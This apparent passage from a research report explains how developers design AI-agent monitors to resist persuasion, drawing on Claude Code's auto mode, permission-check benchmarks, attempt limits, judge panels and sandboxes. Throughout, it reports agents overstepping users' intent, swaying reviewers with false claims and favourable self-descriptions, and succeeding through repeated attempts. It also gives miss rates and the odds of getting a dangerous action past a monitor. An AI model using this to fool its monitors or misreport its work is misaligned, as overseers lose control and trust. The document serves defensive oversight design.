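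A proper test would keep the trained overseer fixed and expose it to increasingly strong persuaders, including some trained against it. The test would also need to include valid objections, because an overseer that ignored everyone would be dangerous too. The people responsible for an overseer need to be able to correct it, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that making models harder to persuade could also make them harder to control.

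## Designing oversight so that persuasion has less effect

A developer can try to train an overseer to resist arguments better, or can leave it unchanged and control what it reads, how often an agent can make requests, and who else has to agree. None of these controls requires an overseer as capable as the agent, but each has a drawback, usually that it blocks some harmless work or uses more computing.

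### Removing the agent's explanations

The best-documented case is auto mode, Claude Code's automated check. It began as a research preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a middle option between approving every action and skipping the checks. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, most interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

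Anthropic shows the monitor only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It hides the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for its actions. It also hides what the agent's tools return, such as the contents of a web page, because that can contain planted instructions.

Anthropic tested other arrangements before settling on this one. When the monitor could also read the agent's messages and tool results, it missed more of a set of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. The test added both kinds of text at once, so it can't show how many of the extra misses came from persuasion. The monitor missed the fewest actions when it saw only the commands, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

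The removed text also contains facts that would show some actions are harmless, a drawback Anthropic accepts. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job, and the agent looks up the job's number. The monitor sees the command to cancel the job with that number but not the result of the lookup, so it can't tell whether the agent found the number or made it up.

The monitor blocks an action only if both a quick check and a slower one flag it, so its errors also depend on both checks.

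| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the needless blocks but more than doubles the misses. That tradeoff may suit routine coding, where an 8.5% rate of needless blocks would make the product tiresome. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode for such work and checking each action by hand.

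### When the rules are missing

The monitor does much worse when the user's request is vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. The benchmark deliberately left some limits unstated. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. In live runs, the checks approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed.

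The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, and had the checks judge the same actions again.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
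| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only rules that were not in the request or in anything the agent had read. No overseer could have applied those rules reliably, however well it resisted persuasion. The sentences came from the answer key, so a real user's instructions would probably help less.

Yang and colleagues also measured how hiding tool results affects errors, testing nine models with the same procedure. When requests were vague, adding tool results and facts about the affected files or jobs left misses almost unchanged (58% before, 59% after) but cut needless blocks from 25% to 16%. When requests stated their limits, adding tool results alone cut misses from 9% to 2%. Misses fell most, from 60% to 4%, for commands that cancelled a job by its number, because only the tool results showed whose job it was.

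None of these agents was trying to persuade the checks, and the researchers did not test the checks against instructions planted in the text they read. The findings therefore show what a monitor loses by not seeing tool results, but not how much security it gains.

### Limiting attempts

To limit repeated requests from an agent, Claude Code's auto mode pauses and asks the user to decide after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The first limit stops an agent that is stuck on one goal, and the second applies when blocks are spread through a long session.

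The table shows the chance that at least one dangerous action gets through before a limit takes effect. The chances are calculated from the two miss rates Anthropic measured, assuming that the attempts are independent.

| Misses per attempt | One attempt | Limit of three | Limit of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 5.7% | 16% | 69% |
| 17% | 17% | 43% | 98% |

In practice, attempts are rarely independent, but a limit of three refusals still protects far better than a limit of twenty. A limit of twenty is more useful for detecting that something has gone wrong in the session than for stopping a determined agent.

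A strict limit rarely interrupts harmless work if needless blocks are rare and unrelated. At a rate of 0.4%, the monitor would needlessly block about twenty of every 5,000 actions it reviews, and the chance of it wrongly blocking all of any three given actions would be about 1 in 16 million. But Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks information about the user's systems. In that case, the monitor will keep making the same mistake, and the limit will interrupt harmless work much more often.

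Handing the decision to a person helps only if the person checks the command. Suppose each attempt to persuade the monitor to approve a dangerous command has a 17% chance of success, and the agent makes up to three attempts. The monitor approves the command in 43% of cases and passes the decision to the user in the other 57%. If the user approves 86% of dangerous commands, as the testers did in the August study, the overall chance of a wrong approval is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.86, or about 92%. If the user approves only 10%, it is 49%. Ending the session after the third failed attempt, instead of asking the user, would keep it at 43%.

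A user whom the system consults only after three refusals has more reason to be careful than a tester approving a stream of routine requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its requests to run a command, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But people may also miss what the monitor misses. In the August study, the monitor let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six.

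When an unattended run reached the limit on blocked actions, Anthropic originally ended the process because no person was available to consult. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few needless blocks from ending a long job, but it also means the limit no longer restricts the number of attempts. OpenAI's Codex instead interrupts the agent's current run after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

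The developer also has to decide how much explanation to give with a refusal. Claude Code usually names only the rule that the action broke, while Codex returns a written rationale. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. A fuller explanation helps an honest agent correct its plan, but a dishonest agent can also use it to learn which objection to answer.

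### Starting each review afresh

For each decision, a developer can give a new copy of the reviewer model only the rules, the current proposal and the evidence, instead of the whole conversation. This removes the accumulated arguments and any drift from the reviewer's original role. It also prevents the reviewer from mistaking a reply to a refusal for new evidence, as some reviewers did in the experiments by Yao and colleagues.

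The reviewer should also be separate from the agent that did the work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate identical work as more correct and less harmful when it appears to be their own. The bias seemed stronger for poor work, where an overseer most needs to be strict, and letting the models reason did not remove it. Trębacz and colleagues add that an agent trained to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle.

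However, a reviewer with no record of its earlier refusals may give a rejected proposal the same chance of approval every time, which is when repeated asking works best. Software outside the model therefore has to count the attempts. Some models are also better at holding a position when they can see that they took it earlier, as GPT-5.1 was in the legal experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, so a developer would have to test the model in question.

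A fresh reviewer can also miss important instructions. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish any changes, the monitor treats this as a reason to block publishing. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, so it will miss it if the software has condensed the history and dropped that message. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

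### Asking several reviewers

Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a proposal, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. If they always make the same errors, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third reviewers add nothing but cost.

AI judges are somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. They summarised the results as an effective number of independent judges,

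n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56 on one dataset, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. They were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. With independent errors, it would have been right about 98% of the time.

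Those three models came from three companies. Copies of one model should gain less, because they have the same blind spots and differ only through randomness in how they generate text. Hossain and colleagues tested a similar case with two small judges trained identically except for the random seed. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The errors of exact copies would probably be even more correlated.

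Larger panels run into the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Together, they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The panel got 72.0% right, and its best member got 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because answers were marked against the majority view of 100 people. A developer can't always know in advance which judge will be best, but more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

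Mixing strong and weak models on a panel of judges makes their errors less alike but doesn't necessarily make the panel's verdict more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% for three leading models.

Taking a majority vote among reviewers protects against mistakes that most of them would not make, but not against an argument that most of them find convincing. If an argument has a 30% chance of persuading each of three reviewers, independently, it has only a 22% chance of persuading a majority. If the chance for each reviewer is 60%, the chance of persuading a majority is 65%, so voting gives a worse result than using a single reviewer.

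An overseer whose main job is to stop harm can instead require all three reviewers to approve. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong approval falls from 10% for one reviewer to 0.1% for all three, and the argument that persuades each reviewer 60% of the time succeeds 22% of the time. This rule also blocks more harmless actions. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of them, the three together could block up to 3%.

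### Checking claims against evidence

False claims swayed reviewers more than arguments or threats did in the experiments by Smith and colleagues, and code reviewers often repeated an agent's unsupported claims as established facts. A reviewer that judges claims by how convincing they are will have trouble with false or unsupported ones. It needs to identify what evidence would show a claim to be true, then check for that evidence.

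The safest evidence comes from a source other than the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and gives the monitor the answer. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private. Anthropic added this kind of information, along with clearer rules on handling data, after the safety company Apollo Research attacked the monitor with artificial examples. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the gain may have come from the new rules rather than the added information.

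OpenAI found that its code reviewer caught more real bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run programs.

An overseer with access to evidence can still be misled if it relies on the agent's description. In one test in *Gaming the Judge*, two agents completed nearly the same share of 50 web tasks, but one had instructions to describe its work in a favourable light. Two AI judges overestimated that agent's success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points, although they also had screenshots. Giving judges a checklist of the task's requirements helped in some cases, but making judges more resistant to persuasion often led them to mark more successful work as failed.

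An overseer can also find the relevant fact and then discount it. When Yang and colleagues stated the limits of each request, Codex's reviewer correctly rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised in one run. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated as high risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium risk, usually because the harm looked small or reversible. The reviewers in Smith and colleagues' experiments also gave way when an agent argued that a real flaw wasn't serious. A developer can prevent this by making the overseer first decide whether the rules permit the action, and treat the answer as final. However, the overseer can then no longer overlook a trivial violation.

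Some rules need no judgement. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted workspace whose limits the software enforces. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. No argument can change what a sandbox permits, but someone has to configure it, and a tight one blocks legitimate work. Similarly, Claude Code's monitor should never approve certain actions, including sending a user's code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to allow one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

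Checking takes time and computing power, and evidence can be dangerous to read because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. The overseer cannot get evidence for some claims. Treating those claims as unproven protects against invented facts, but it also means rejecting some true claims or sending them to a person.

### Silence or cross-examination

Developers disagree about whether an overseer should read the agent's account. Anthropic built its monitor to judge the agent by its actions rather than its statements. OpenAI's reviewer in Codex reads the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does.

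Each company's published figures come from its own tests, so they can't settle which design is better. On the vague requests in Yang and colleagues' experiments, Codex's reviewer approved 92% of forbidden actions and blocked 10% of permitted ones, while Claude Code's monitor approved 67% and blocked 42%. Explanations would produce this pattern if they made an overseer more lenient with both good and bad work, as they did with the image judges that Cai and colleagues tested. But the two products use different models, and each overseer judged its own product's agent, so the explanations may not be the cause.

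Some people want overseers to read more than an agent's actions, because actions alone can hide intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues for reading the reasoning that models write while they work, because it offers a rare view of how they make decisions, though one that may not last. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not defend against a model that strategically hides its intentions, and they recommend also monitoring the model's reasoning. This differs from letting the agent argue for its actions, since reasoning isn't normally addressed to the overseer. Reasoning can still influence an overseer, as GPT-5.6 Sol's sympathetic summaries of the July transcripts showed.

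Cross-examination goes further, because the overseer chooses the questions and can look for contradictions in the answers. In a debate, an opponent does some of this for the overseer. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared five strategies, including interrogation and debate, across five monitoring models and two types of task, and found that none was best in every case. GPT-5 needed only to watch the agent directly. One form of debate raised GPT-4o's score by 0.31, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of good and bad behaviour. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained less from every strategy, which is discouraging because the cheapest overseers need the most help.

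Developers can combine designs. Anthropic regards its monitor and the monitoring of reasoning as complementary, since a model that conceals bad reasoning may still take an action that breaks a rule, and one whose actions look harmless may reveal its intent in its reasoning. The combination is safest if the overseer that reads the agent's words can block an action but can't lift a block. A persuasive explanation then can't overturn the other overseer's block, even when that overseer has blocked a harmless action by mistake.

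Keeping the AI from arguing its case to the monitor suits decisions that depend mainly on what the user asked for and what the action would do, such as whether to delete files, publish code or send data. The user's instructions and a few independently gathered facts are usually enough to decide. These decisions come up many times a day, and a wrong approval may do permanent harm, while a needless block often means only that the AI has to try again.

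Explanations are more useful when they show the overseer where to look. Whoever writes a long proof or a large code change can point to the step or test that matters, and the reviewer can check it. A reviewer of research methods may need to know why a study departed from its plan, and can compare the answer with dated records. In such cases the overseer can ask questions, verify the answers and ignore whatever it can't verify.

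The hardest cases require a judgement, such as whether a flaw is serious or a use of personal data is necessary. An overseer may lack the context to decide if it doesn't see the AI's arguments, but seeing them exposes it to the kind of argument that worked best in code review. An opposing critic may help if it is better than the overseer at spotting bad proposals. Otherwise, a developer can replace the judgement with a written threshold where one exists, and leave the remaining cases to a person who has time to examine them.
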